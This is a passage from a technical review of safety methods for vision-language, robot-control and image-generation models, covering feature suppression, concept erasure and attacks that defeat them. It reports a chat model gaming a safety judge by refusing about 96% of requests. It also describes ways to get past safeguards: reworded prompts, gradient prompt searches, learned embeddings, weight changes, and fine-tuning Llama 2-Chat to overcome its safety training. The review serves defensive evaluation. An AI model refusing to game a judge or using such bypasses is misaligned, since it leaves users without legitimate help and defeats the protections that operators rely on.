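Qwen3-VL-32B sorts the concepts using instructions from the researchers that include worked examples. In these examples, "weapon" scores 0.98 as a concept to remove, and "refusal" scores 0.99 as one to preserve. If "refusal" is among the top-ranked desirable concepts, the constant boost may partly be a push towards refusing.

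Replacing Qwen with InternVL3.5-38B as the labeller changed little. Safety on JailBreakV, measured here by a second classifier, RoBERTa-SafeEdit, fell from 0.903 to 0.891, and MMMU accuracy rose slightly. The results therefore don't depend on one labeller's quirks. But both models followed the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels would suit a particular operator. For example, a museum's chatbot needs to discuss weapons, but a label attached to a single noun can't reflect that need.

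The benchmarks also reflect judgements about what is harmful. MM-SafetyBench has categories for legal, financial and health advice. One JailBreakV prompt tells the model to play an amoral character and asks which military tactics could conquer a small country. The researchers count DACO's refusal as a success, but a history teacher might reasonably want an answer.

On MM-SafetyBench's health questions, the two classifiers gave the unfiltered model very different scores, 0.928 from Qwen3Guard and 0.437 from RoBERTa-SafeEdit. With DACO, both scores were above 0.99. An operator of a medical chatbot would also need to know whether the answers still contained useful medical information.

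### One average for all harm

DACO uses a single average to represent weapons, fraud, sexual content and every other kind of harm. Suppose four harmful concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1. The cosine between their average and each of them is 1/√4 = 0.5. DACO's threshold requires a cosine of at least 0.89, so it would not label features that point in any of these four directions.

If many harmful directions instead have a cosine of ρ with one another, each has a cosine of about √ρ with their average, so ρ must be at least about 0.79 to pass the threshold. The method therefore depends on the model representing harmful concepts in similar directions. Any two features it labels undesirable must also have a cosine of at least 0.58, compared with an average of about 0.02 for pairs of features in these SAEs.

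Luo and colleagues found that concepts with related meanings form separate clusters for subjects such as food, clothing and buildings. If harmful concepts also form several clusters, one average will represent some of them poorly. The researchers considered using several averages but used only one to reduce computation. Since the labelling happens only once, before anyone uses the filter, this seems a weak reason to risk missing a category of harmful concepts.

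DACO nevertheless improved the score in every category of both benchmarks. A general direction for wrongdoing may cover all the categories. Alternatively, the constant boost may cause much of the improvement, since increasing it made answers safer and lowered MMMU accuracy. Testing the removal and the boost separately would help distinguish these explanations.

The features' names don't settle the question either. For a request to write a ransom email, the nine most active features included some closest to "criminal record", "money laundering" and "aggressiveness", and others closest to "questionnaire", "capitalization" and "promptness". Luo and colleagues count "shooting script", a film-making term, as matching the request's intent.

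### What the benchmarks and judges can miss

Both benchmarks are fixed lists of requests that weren't designed to defeat DACO. An attacker who knew the dictionary could look for wording or small image changes that kept the undesirable features inactive. Asking for a long, harmless introduction might also delay the harmful part until after the 50th token. The researchers suggest adjusting the length of the intervention during the answer, and they warn that someone could reverse the method to weaken a model's safeguards.

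Experiments on text-only chat models show why attacks aimed at the filtered model matter. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) passed activations through an SAE without suppressing any particular features. This made attacks much less successful, but the stronger of two methods still worked about a fifth of the time when it optimised its prompts against the modified model. DACO could do better or worse, and we can't tell which from either benchmark.

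JailBreakV is also a weak test of whether a filter understands images and text together. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a safety classifier judge JailBreakV's basic requests with and without their images. The classifier judged 65.36% of the requests unsafe with the image, and it also judged nearly all of these (65.00% of the total) unsafe from the text alone. A filter could therefore do well by reacting only to the words. Hu and colleagues consider MM-SafetyBench less prone to this problem.

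A related weakness is that the judges, Qwen3Guard and RoBERTa-SafeEdit, read only text. If the model answered the bleach question with "serve it cold with plenty of sugar", neither could detect what the user was about to serve. Hu and colleagues tested other judges on 100 unsafe answers to harmless-sounding questions about risky images. A text-only classifier caught none of them, and a version that could read images caught five. GPT-4o, given the image and detailed instructions, caught 84.

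Qwen3Guard makes mistakes on ordinary text too. Its developers report that its larger versions have an average F1 score of about 84% on English answers (Qwen, 2025). They also trained a chat model with Qwen3Guard's approval as its only reward, and the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing about 96% of requests. To avoid rewarding this kind of gaming, they used other judges for the evaluation.

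Luo and colleagues used Qwen3Guard's scores on JailBreakV to study the labelling threshold and the size of the boost, though they didn't train DACO on its verdicts. The final settings may therefore suit this judge and benchmark especially well. But DACO also made large gains with RoBERTa-SafeEdit as the judge, and its low over-refusal rate shows that it doesn't refuse everything. DACO very probably makes answers to these requests safer, but a score of 0.984 doesn't mean that 98.4% of answers to new image-and-text attacks would be safe.

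### A dictionary for robot-control models

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and produces a robot's movements. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, built a dictionary of 128 concepts for such models, using 40 example sentences for each. A language model gave every concept a harm weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. When the robot receives an instruction, sparse coding finds the strengths zᵢ, and the filter adds them up into a harm score:

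s = Σ wᵢ|zᵢ|

If s is above 0.85, the filter reduces the strengths of the eight riskiest concepts by 60%. Otherwise it changes nothing, whereas DACO boosts desirable features on every request.

Because the score is a sum, concepts can trigger the filter together even if none would alone. Suppose "gasoline" has a weight of 0.9 and a strength of 0.8, so it adds 0.72 to the score, which is below the threshold. If "stove" adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the total is 0.90 and the filter acts. However, an instruction to take the gasoline off the stove could score about the same as an instruction to put it there.

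Wen and colleagues report cutting attack success by more than 70%, which is true of most of their tests:

| Test | Model | Attack success without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly dangerous instructions (Libero-Harm) | OpenVLA | 84.7% | 7.8% |
| Openly dangerous instructions (Libero-Harm) | π0.5 | 86.3% | 9.1% |
| Jailbreaks in the instruction (BadRobot) | Llama-3.2-Vision | 73.8% | 6.3% |
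| Jailbreaks in the instruction (BadRobot) | Qwen2-VL | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| Jailbreaks of action generation (RoboPair) | LLaVA | 50.3% | 19.5% |

The reduction on RoboPair was about 61%, and an existing defence did almost as well, at 20.3%. On harmless tasks, OpenVLA's success rate fell only from 78.6% to 75.8%. In longer household tasks, a different model's success rate fell from 66.5% to 59.2%, compared with 29.8% under a safety prompt.

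Wen and colleagues also tested whether individual directions control the concepts they are named after. When they weakened only the "gasoline" direction, unsafe behaviour on gasoline-related tasks fell by 63.5 points, while success on similar harmless tasks fell by 1.7 points. This is more direct evidence of selective control than DACO's overall scores.

The filter covers only the hazards in its dictionary. With a dictionary built for the household tasks, 27.6% of Libero-Harm attacks succeeded against one model, compared with 10.9% when the dictionary came from Libero-Harm itself. A robot in a new workplace would therefore need a dictionary that includes that workplace's hazards.

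## Erasing a concept from a model's weights

Erasure edits a model's weights once so that the model no longer produces a concept under ordinary prompts, whereas suppression has to correct the activations on every run.

Researchers don't always distinguish erasure from suppression. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses "erasure" for a method that suppresses a concept by guiding the generator while it runs, without any training.

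An alternative that takes more compute is to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted images. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski et al., 2026) describes such a model as the gold standard that less compute-intensive methods try to approximate. Retraining removes the influence of those particular images, but a model can learn a concept without them. In the *No Safe Dose* experiments, models whose training pools contained no flagged images still generated unsafe pictures.

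Erasure means that the model no longer produces the concept in response to ordinary prompts. Removal is stronger because it requires that no tested route makes the model produce the concept, so an edit can completely succeed as erasure without achieving removal.

### No filter to leave out

Interest in editing weights grew because methods that act only during generation were so easy to bypass. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* and cite a 2022 tutorial on removing the safety filter "in 5 seconds". An erased model has no separate filter to delete, so anyone who wants the concept back has to find an input that still triggers it, retrain the model or obtain an unedited copy.

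The last of these is easy if the original is already public. Erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 today doesn't change the copies that people downloaded in 2022. Erasure is most useful to a developer who releases a new model only in its edited form. The edit then applies to every user, so a medical illustrator can't have it switched off.

### Training a model against its own guidance

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the usual starting point for work on erasure. Newer methods have overtaken it, but many still use its objective.

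ESD exploits the way samplers follow prompts, which is to exaggerate the difference between the noise predicted with the prompt, ε(x, c), and without it, ε(x):

guided prediction = ε(x) + ω[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where x is the noisy latent and ω is the guidance scale, often about 7.5. ESD makes two copies of the network. One stays frozen, with weights θ\*, and the other, with weights θ, learns to minimise the average of

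‖ε_θ(x, c) − (ε_θ\*(x) − η[ε_θ\*(x, c) − ε_θ\*(x)])‖²

where c is now the name of the concept to erase. The inner bracket is the change that the concept's name makes to the original network's prediction. ESD teaches the new network to make the opposite change, with η setting its size.

Suppose that one entry of the predicted noise is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity". The difference is 0.3, so with η = 1 the training target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. With the original model, the sampler would use 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. With the edited model, it would use 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, if the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2. The prompt "nudity" still shifts the entry by 2.25, but in the opposite direction, which steers the image away from nudity.

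The procedure needs only the concept's name, because the frozen network supplies the training targets. For artistic styles, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* uses η = 1 and 1,000 training iterations.

ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, so it suits concepts that users ask for by name, such as a painter's style. ESD-u trains the other layers and, according to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), is meant for global concepts such as nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

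ESD's training objective includes only the target concept. *CRCE* (2025) identifies this as ESD's main limitation, because the objective doesn't specify which related concepts to erase as well and which to keep.

### Rewriting cross-attention in one step

UCE, from 2024, includes the concepts to keep in its objective and needs no gradual training. It edits the matrices that turn each prompt token's embedding into a key and a value for cross-attention. For each of these matrices, it finds the new version W that minimises

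Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − W_old aᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

Here the cᵢ are embeddings of concepts to erase, the aᵢ are embeddings of their replacements, and the cⱼ are embeddings of concepts to preserve. The erasure sum makes the network treat "nudity" as if the user had typed the replacement, and the preservation sum keeps its response to the other words as it was. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, with the exact solution

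W = W_old (Σᵢ aᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

provided that the last matrix has an inverse.

Adding a third vector to the two-vector example shows what the preservation list does. As before, "person" is (1, 0) and "nudity" is (0.6, 0.8). The new vector, "marble", is (0, 1), and we assume the old matrix leaves every vector unchanged. The engineer wants "nudity" to act like "person".

| Word | Before the edit | Preserving "person" | Preserving "person" and "marble" |
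|---|---|---|---|
| Person | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.12, −0.24) |
| Nudity | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| Marble | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0.16, 0.68) |

With only "person" on the list, the edit meets both goals exactly, but a prompt for marble produces half a unit of "person". Adding "marble" to the list protects it fairly well, but "nudity" then moves only halfway to its replacement. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which makes it easier to satisfy all the goals at once. The goals conflict again as the lists grow or when the target closely resembles something worth keeping.

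The choice of replacement also matters. Most early methods replaced every erased concept with the same neutral concept or an empty prompt. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) measured how erasing one concept affects others and found that a fixed replacement harms those other concepts more than necessary. Its method chooses a replacement for each erased concept.

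MACE, also from 2024, can erase up to a hundred concepts at once. It starts with a closed-form edit similar to UCE's, because attention in the text encoder spreads traces of a target word to its neighbours. In the prompt "a nude woman on a beach", for example, the embedding of "beach" may carry information about nudity. MACE then trains a small adapter for each concept, using masks that show where the concept appears in example images, so that those areas attend less to the target word. Finally, it merges all the adapters into the weights by solving another least-squares problem.

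These adapters use a technique called LoRA, as do most later methods. It adds a product of two thin matrices, BA, to a weight matrix W and trains only B and A. If W has 1,280 rows and 768 columns, it contains about 983,000 numbers, whereas an adapter of rank 16 has about 33,000. After training, the engineer can add BA to W permanently, leaving no separate adapter for anyone to delete.

### Erasure in transformer-based generators

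ESD, UCE and MACE were designed for the U-Nets of early Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux instead use transformers trained by flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image rather than the noise itself. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes ESD as fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 for this reason. That is true of the published procedure, but its underlying idea, training a model against its own guidance, is still used with the newer models.

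*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang et al., 2026) uses an ESD-style objective to train LoRA adapters for the 12-billion-parameter model Flux and the video generator Open-Sora. Flux's text encoder, T5, produces embeddings that represent whole sentences more than single words, so the similarity between two embeddings doesn't reliably show which concepts are unrelated. *EraseAnything++* uses a language model to choose the unrelated concepts instead.

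Their main change is to treat preservation as a limit. At each training step, let g_e be the update direction that most improves erasure and g_p the one that most improves preservation. The method uses g_e as it stands unless it would damage preservation by more than a tolerance ε, in other words unless g_e · g_p < −ε. In that case it uses

d = g_e + λg_p, with λ = (−g_e · g_p − ε) / ‖g_p‖²

For example, let g_e = (3, −2), g_p = (0, 1) and ε = 0.5. The dot product is −2, which is below the allowed −0.5, so λ = 1.5 and d = (3, −0.5). The update keeps its harmless part and reduces the harmful part to the amount allowed. Without a tolerance, training could stall whenever the two goals pointed in opposite directions. Calculating both directions at every step would double the computation, so in practice the method adjusts λ gradually and needs only one calculation per step.

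The limit applies to each training step, so small losses can still add up over a long run. It also covers only the concepts that the language model chose as examples. Miksa and colleagues raise the same objection to UCE, which protects a layer's responses only at selected points, as the "marble" example showed.

BARRIER protects whole regions of activation space. It collects a layer's activations on examples of the target concept and finds the few directions along which they vary most. Along each direction, the edit may act between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the regions on either side are protected. Training penalises changes to the layer's output in the protected regions, along all other directions, and at the average target activation.

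Interval arithmetic can cover a region without testing every point in it. Suppose the target examples lie between −2 and 2 along some direction, measured from their average, and the upper protected region runs from 2 to 5. An edit that adds 0.1 times this coordinate to the output changes the output by 0.2 to 0.5 throughout the protected region. Training penalises those two end values, which limits the change across the whole region.

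In this example, however, the same edit changes the output by at most 0.2 within the target's own range, so along a single direction it affects the target less than its protected neighbours. Miksa and colleagues prove more generally that stronger protection outside the target's range leaves less room for erasure inside it. The engineer still has to choose a compromise by setting the weight of the penalty. On Flux, NudeNet detected fewer body parts with their compromise than with any competing method, and the images matched their prompts as well as the original model's did.

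Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) also call their method, *GRACE*, concept erasure, but it keeps all the original weights frozen. Small added networks correct the activations, and a gate turns each network up only when a large enough share of the activation lies along directions that the method associates with the target. This makes the intervention more selective than a permanent edit. But because the gate depends on the current activation, the networks can't be merged into the weights as a LoRA adapter can. A user with the model's files could leave the networks out, so GRACE suppresses the concept rather than erasing it, and lacks erasure's main advantage for open-weight models.

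### Redirecting unsafe inputs in CLIP

A developer can also edit CLIP instead of the generator. Stable Diffusion and chat models such as LLaVA both use CLIP's encoders, so one edit could make several systems safer.

In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned both of CLIP's encoders on 165,000 sets of four items: a safe image, its caption, and unsafe versions of each. They generated the unsafe captions with Llama 2-Chat, a language model whose safety training they overcame by fine-tuning it on 100 example pairs. They then used an image generator to make the unsafe images from those captions.

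Safe-CLIP's training pulls each unsafe caption towards the original embedding of its safe counterpart and does the same for images. If T₀ is the original text encoder and T the edited one, the goal is

T(unsafe caption) ≈ T₀(safe caption)

A matching pair of losses keeps the embeddings of safe captions and images close to where they were. The edited encoders can then replace the originals in Stable Diffusion or LLaVA without retraining those models.

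Poppi and colleagues tested the modified model on image and caption search. When they used an unsafe caption to search a collection of safe and unsafe images, the matching safe image came first 8.0% of the time, up from 2.0% with the original CLIP. When they used an unsafe image to search captions, the matching safe caption came first 19.1% of the time, up from 4.5%. These rates are low partly because only one item counts as correct for each query.

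How often the top result is unsafe matters more for safety. The table gives this percentage for real images from three sources. NudeNet's training images and the web collection show nudity and pornography, while SMID covers subjects such as harm and discrimination. DataComp is a CLIP model trained from scratch on filtered data.

| Search | Model | NudeNet images | Web collection | SMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
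| Unsafe text, looking for images | CLIP | 57.1 | 55.2 | 47.8 |
| | DataComp | 55.6 | 49.7 | 64.0 |
| | Safe-CLIP | 8.4 | 9.8 | 16.7 |
| Unsafe image, looking for text | CLIP | 65.6 | 57.4 | 41.4 |
| | DataComp | 61.4 | 56.2 | 45.6 |
| | Safe-CLIP | 28.8 | 24.7 | 34.5 |

Training on filtered data barely helped and sometimes gave worse results than the original model. Editing the weights worked much better and took fewer resources. Safe-CLIP was much less effective on unsafe images than on unsafe text, and it improved results on SMID images by only about seven points.

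The edit also damaged CLIP's general abilities. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, measured how accurately different versions classify images from 11 standard datasets using only the class names. They retrained Safe-CLIP themselves for this comparison:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the safe pairs only | 67.3% |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% |
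| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% |

Yousaf and colleagues attribute part of the loss to badly matched pairs. In one training example, the unsafe caption describes a gun lying on a table near a child, while its safe counterpart is about a bundt cake and some fruit. Moving the unsafe caption's embedding towards such a different caption distorts the embedding space more than safety requires. SafeR-CLIP instead redirects each unsafe caption to the closest of all the safe captions, which in this case is about a kid at a table with some food. It also stops pushing unsafe items away from other safe captions that would have been good matches, and it begins training with the easiest pairs.

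These changes recovered 8 of the 22 points that Safe-CLIP had lost. Seven points are lost even when the fine-tuning uses no unsafe material, so better redirection can't recover those. In image generation, the two methods were equally safe in this study, with harmful-image rates of about 16% on I2P.

Other results for SafeR-CLIP conflict. Yousaf and colleagues used unsafe NudeNet images as queries and found that only 10.7% of the top captions were unsafe. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar search with different captions, in which 70.3% were unsafe, no better than the original CLIP. The redirection apparently depends heavily on which unsafe captions are available to match.

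### Redirecting only what is unsafe

ShieldCLIP corrects another fault in the training data. Safe-CLIP treats every generated caption and image as unsafe, but a caption about fraud may yield a picture of an ordinary office. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues built a new set of 195,000 examples and used automatic classifiers to label each generated caption and image separately. Both were unsafe in only 52.3% of the pairs, just one was in 38.9%, and neither was in 8.8%. People agreed with the classifiers on 86% of captions and 81% of images.

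Training then depends on the labels. It keeps safe items near their original embeddings and redirects unsafe ones. If a pair is mixed, only the unsafe half moves. The following table shows the share of I2P images that NudeNet or Q16 flagged, in per cent, and includes ESD and UCE for comparison:

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 38.1 | 33.6 |
| ESD | 37.0 | 33.4 |
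| UCE | 24.3 | 38.8 |
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8 | 8.2 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 16.8 | – |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5 | 4.6 |

ESD hardly changed the rate, and UCE made SDXL worse. All of I2P's categories are hard to cover with methods that erase concepts by name, but even on the sexual prompts, ESD lowered the rate for Stable Diffusion 1.4 only from 24.1% to 21.5%. At its strongest setting, Schramowski and colleagues' suppression method reached 11.8% overall on the same model, so moving protection into the weights does not in itself make it more effective.

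NudeNet and Q16 also labelled ShieldCLIP's training images, which could have biased the results in its favour. But LlavaGuard, a classifier not used in training, showed a similar drop, from 24.8% to 1.8%. The 3.5% rate is lower than the roughly 9% of false alarms that Schramowski and colleagues estimated for the NudeNet and Q16 test, which suggests that ShieldCLIP also makes harmless pictures blander.

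Better data and selective training each account for much of the gain. Safe-CLIP's rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 21.8% to 8.1% when the researchers trained it on the new examples. Training with ShieldCLIP's objective on the old examples, with separate labels added, gave a rate of 7.4%.

Redirection reduces harmful output from chat models, but it can also stop them from recognising an emergency. With ShieldCLIP as its image encoder, LLaVA gave harmful descriptions of 12.5% of the NudeNet images, down from 58.6%. In one example, however, the original model described a sink full of what looked like blood and suggested that someone had been injured, while the edited versions described a sink filled with water. A model that can't recognise blood can't tell a user to call an ambulance, and a detector that reads CLIP's embeddings could no longer use such an encoder to find gore.

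Editing CLIP also loses much of what makes erasure attractive for open models. The edited encoder fits into Stable Diffusion without further changes, but so does the original, which anyone can download and swap back in about as easily as they could delete a safety checker. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux also encode the prompt with T5, so a safer CLIP controls only part of what reaches the generator.

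### Editing named directions in the weights

The erasure methods above start from a concept's name or from pairs of examples, and none uses a concept dictionary. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find the parts of CLIP's image encoder that handle unsafe concepts. Its method, SITH, needs no training and almost no data.

An attention head gathers information from parts of an image and writes it into the activation that later layers read. One matrix per head, W_VO, determines what it writes. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate channels:

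W_VO = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each channel responds to the direction uᵢ in its input and writes the direction vᵢ, with strength σᵢ. SITH describes each written direction as a combination of five concepts from ConceptNet, a dictionary of more than 1.3 million terms. It chooses them with a version of matching pursuit that favours related concepts, so that the description makes sense. One channel's description combines "pink red", "scarlet reds" and "red telephone". Gentile and colleagues note that two popular concept lists were unsuitable because their makers had filtered out unsafe words.

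GPT-5-mini then rated the 4,096 channels in the last four layers from 1 to 5 for how closely their concepts relate to seven kinds of unsafe content. The researchers set σ to 0 for channels rated 4 or 5, which cancels them, and to −1 for channels rated 3, which reverses them. Oddly, the channels rated 3 get the more drastic edit even though they are less closely related to unsafe content.

The effect on safety was tiny. With unsafe captions as queries, the matching safe image appeared among the top ten results 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3%. With unsafe images as queries, the matching safe caption did so 40.4% of the time, up from 38.9%. Safe-CLIP scored 46.3% and 62.3% on the same two measures. Results for safe queries also hardly changed.

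The technique can work on other concepts. Gentile and colleagues also cancelled channels related to backgrounds to stop CLIP from identifying birds by their surroundings, and accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Backgrounds may occupy clearer channels than violence or nudity do. Unsafe concepts could also be spread across many channels that each look harmless, or lie in earlier layers and other parts of the network that SITH didn't edit.

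### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

An unedited generator makes a coherent picture even from a meaningless prompt such as "asdf hjasfk". So when an edited model responds to "a dog" with a coherent picture of something else, the picture doesn't show whether the model has lost the ability to draw dogs or only the connection between the word and that ability.

Lu and colleagues describe two mechanisms for erasing a concept. In avoidance, the edit steers generation away from the concept but may leave the knowledge needed to draw it intact. In destruction, the edit makes images of the concept unlikely no matter what guides the generator. One destructive method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on pictures of the concept, so the model gets worse at denoising them. Another fine-tunes a copy of the model to produce the concept more often, then subtracts the resulting change in weights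 from the original model.

When Lu and colleagues gradually strengthened each edit, the destructive methods tended to replace the concept with one consistent substitute, as if the prompt still steered the model toward the concept but the model could produce only the nearest alternative. ESD replaced it with a varied mixture of images, much like the model's output without a prompt.

For methods that Lu and colleagues did not test, the objective and the choice of weights give some indication:

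| Method | Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | Avoidance | Tests by Lu and colleagues |
| UCE | Avoidance | Tests by Lu and colleagues |
| MACE | Mixed | Assessment by Lu and colleagues |
| EraseAnything++ | Probably avoidance | Its objective resembles ESD's |
| BARRIER | Probably avoidance | It trains the target prompt to act like another prompt |
| GRACE | Avoidance | The original weights stay the same |
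| Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP, ShieldCLIP | Avoidance | The generator's denoising network stays the same |
| SITH | Partly destruction | It cancels some channels and reverses others |

Most erasure methods, including the newest, teach the model to avoid a concept rather than destroy its knowledge of it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes concepts erased with ESD as irrecoverable, but Lu and colleagues recovered many of them. Destructive methods resisted recovery better but did more harm to unrelated concepts.

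The two mechanisms are better seen as ends of a scale, since some methods looked destructive in one test and avoidant in another. Lu and colleagues studied only ten kinds of object and three artistic styles, and left abstract concepts such as violence for later work. How these methods act on the content that safety filters target is therefore still mostly inferred.

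## Robustness to adversarial prompts and images

Most erased models still hold the knowledge they need to draw the forbidden concept, so the protection depends on how hard that knowledge is to reach. The answer is different for each kind of attacker. If A is the set of inputs that an attacker can supply, the quantity to keep low is

worst case for A = max over a in A of P(the concept appears | a)

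No experiment can try every input, so a measured attack success rate is only a lower bound on this worst case. An attacker with more access has a larger set A, so the worst case is at least as high.

Attackers fall into five broad classes:

- Anyone with a text box can reword a request.
- A program can search for prompts automatically. Some searches never touch the filtered model. Others use its gradients, which tell the program how each small change to the input would change the output.
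- Someone who runs the model can skip the words and supply a text embedding directly, including one that no prompt produces.
- Where the system accepts pictures, a user can supply an image with altered pixels.
- Someone who holds the weights can change them.

A user of a hosted service can reword prompts, search by trial and error, and upload altered images. Someone who has downloaded the model can do all of this and also change its weights, which few defences are built to withstand. Meta-Unlearning is meant to stop a model from relearning an erased concept, but when Miksa and colleagues tested it on Flux with ordinary prompts, NudeNet still detected 521 exposed body parts, compared with 605 for the unedited model.

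### Rewording a request

Rewording a prompt gets past a defence that has learned little more than a concept's usual names. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) finds that models that handle both text and images in one network can generate accurate images of things they can't accurately describe. Leading models reproduced famous film posters almost perfectly but got important details wrong when asked to describe them. The same gap affects safety training. A model trained on text alone to refuse a concept still drew it when the request used a rarer expression.

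Keyword lists share this weakness, so the finding partly supports using filters that inspect the image as it is generated, where the prompt's wording matters less. It also suggests that deriving a concept's direction from a list of names is risky, since many CLIP features respond only to images or only to text.

Plain paraphrases are enough to defeat several erasure methods. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) compared 15 methods under four kinds of attack, two of which use only paraphrases of the target or the names of neighbouring concepts. ESD, UCE and RECE (a later relative of UCE) were broadly vulnerable to all four.

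### How the attacker's access changes the result

Miksa and colleagues tested their own method, BARRIER, and six others on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used three published attacks. Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts without access to the edited model, UnlearnDiffAtk searches for prompts with the help of its gradients, and Circumventing Concept Erasure learns a new text embedding. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with ordinary requests for comparison:

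| Method | Ordinary requests | Prompt search, no access | Prompt search, gradients | Learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 74.7 | 90.5 | 90.3 | 94.7 |
| UCE | 20.0 | 35.8 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| ESD | 3.2 | 35.8 | 43.2 | 86.3 |
| MACE | 6.3 | 5.3 | 41.9 | 66.3 |
| RECE | 4.2 | 9.5 | 53.1 | 46.3 |
| BARRIER | 3.2 | 16.8 | 37.9 | 13.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 66.3 |
| STEREO | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

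ESD looks about as good as STEREO on ordinary requests, but against a learned embedding it fails in 86% of attempts, compared with 4% for STEREO. AdvUnlearn is close to perfect against both prompt searches but fails in about two-thirds of attempts against the embedding attack, so a developer who tested it only with prompts would have wrongly concluded that it had removed nudity.

Most of these rates are multiples of 1/95, which suggests that the test used 95 prompts. If so, the difference between 2.1% and 4.2% is two prompts, which is too few to rank the methods by.

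An attacker who can supply embeddings can supply the embedding of any prompt that already works, so BARRIER's worst case against such an attacker must be at least the 37.9% achieved with less access. The attack with more access reached only 13.7% because its search missed embeddings that work. The same reasoning applies to RECE, and to MACE, for which the search without access did slightly worse than simply asking. The most useful number for each method is the highest in its row among attacks that need no more access than the attacker will have.

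Saha and colleagues ran the same three attacks. For the five edited models that appear in both studies, their rates under attack are within about three points of those in the table. They also erased the style of Van Gogh and the object "garbage truck", and here the effect of access was even larger:

| Method | Van Gogh, prompt search | Van Gogh, learned embedding | Garbage truck, prompt search | Garbage truck, learned embedding |
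|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 35.9 | 27.2 | 40.0 | 93.8 |
| RACE | 2.8 | 95.5 | 15.9 | 92.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.0 | 54.9 | 2.0 | 91.3 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 9.8 |

Both prompt searches used gradients. RACE, like AdvUnlearn, trains the model against attacks. The embedding attack produced a recognisable Van Gogh 65.5% of the time on the unedited model, less often than on the model edited by RACE. This also suggests that a single attack is a noisy measure of what a model can still generate.

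### Training against the attack

AdvUnlearn and STEREO owe their low rates to adversarial training. In general form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

max over c′ in A of L_erase(θ, c′) + β · L_keep(θ)

The first term is the erasure loss on the worst input an attack can find. The second protects other images, and β sets its weight. Training alternates between attacking the current model and repairing it. RECE works similarly, but replaces gradual training with repeated UCE-style edits that target embeddings that would bring the concept back.

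The choice of A matters most. AdvUnlearn trains against altered prompts, which reach only some of the possible embeddings. The training leaves the rest largely untouched, and the embedding attack searches among those. STEREO looks for embeddings that restore the concept and then erases those as well, which is why it remains robust in the last column.

Saha and colleagues' method, PARSE, is closer to a concept dictionary than the others. It ranks each word in the text encoder's vocabulary by how closely its effect on denoising matches the target concept's. The closest matches give directions to erase, and the other words give directions to keep. Before erasing, PARSE removes from the erase directions whatever they share with the keep directions.

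In the two-vector example, "person" is (1, 0) and "nudity" is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the part of "nudity" that lies along "person" leaves (0, 0.8). Projecting that direction out changes a nude person from (1.6, 0.8) to (1.6, 0) and leaves a clothed person at (1, 0), whereas the simple projection discussed earlier turned both into (0.64, −0.48). However, the lists of words to keep average about 40,000 entries, far more than the activation has dimensions. Those words almost certainly span the whole space, so an edit that protected all of them exactly could erase nothing.

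PARSE then attacks its own result. It searches for an embedding that brings the concept back, adds the new direction to the erase list if it is strong enough and does not conflict with the keep list, and repeats this up to five times. For nudity, the word lists did most of the work, and the loop stopped most of the attacks that still got through:

| Version of PARSE | Direct requests | Prompt search, no access | Prompt search, gradients | Learned embedding |
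|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 65.2 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Word lists only | 2.1 | 20.0 | 27.0 | 24.0 |
| With the attack loop | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Testing with direct requests doesn't distinguish the two versions. The word lists contained every direction needed to block direct requests for nudity, but they lacked others that an attack could find. A safety dictionary built from names or typical examples probably has the same gaps, and attacking the filter is one way to find them.

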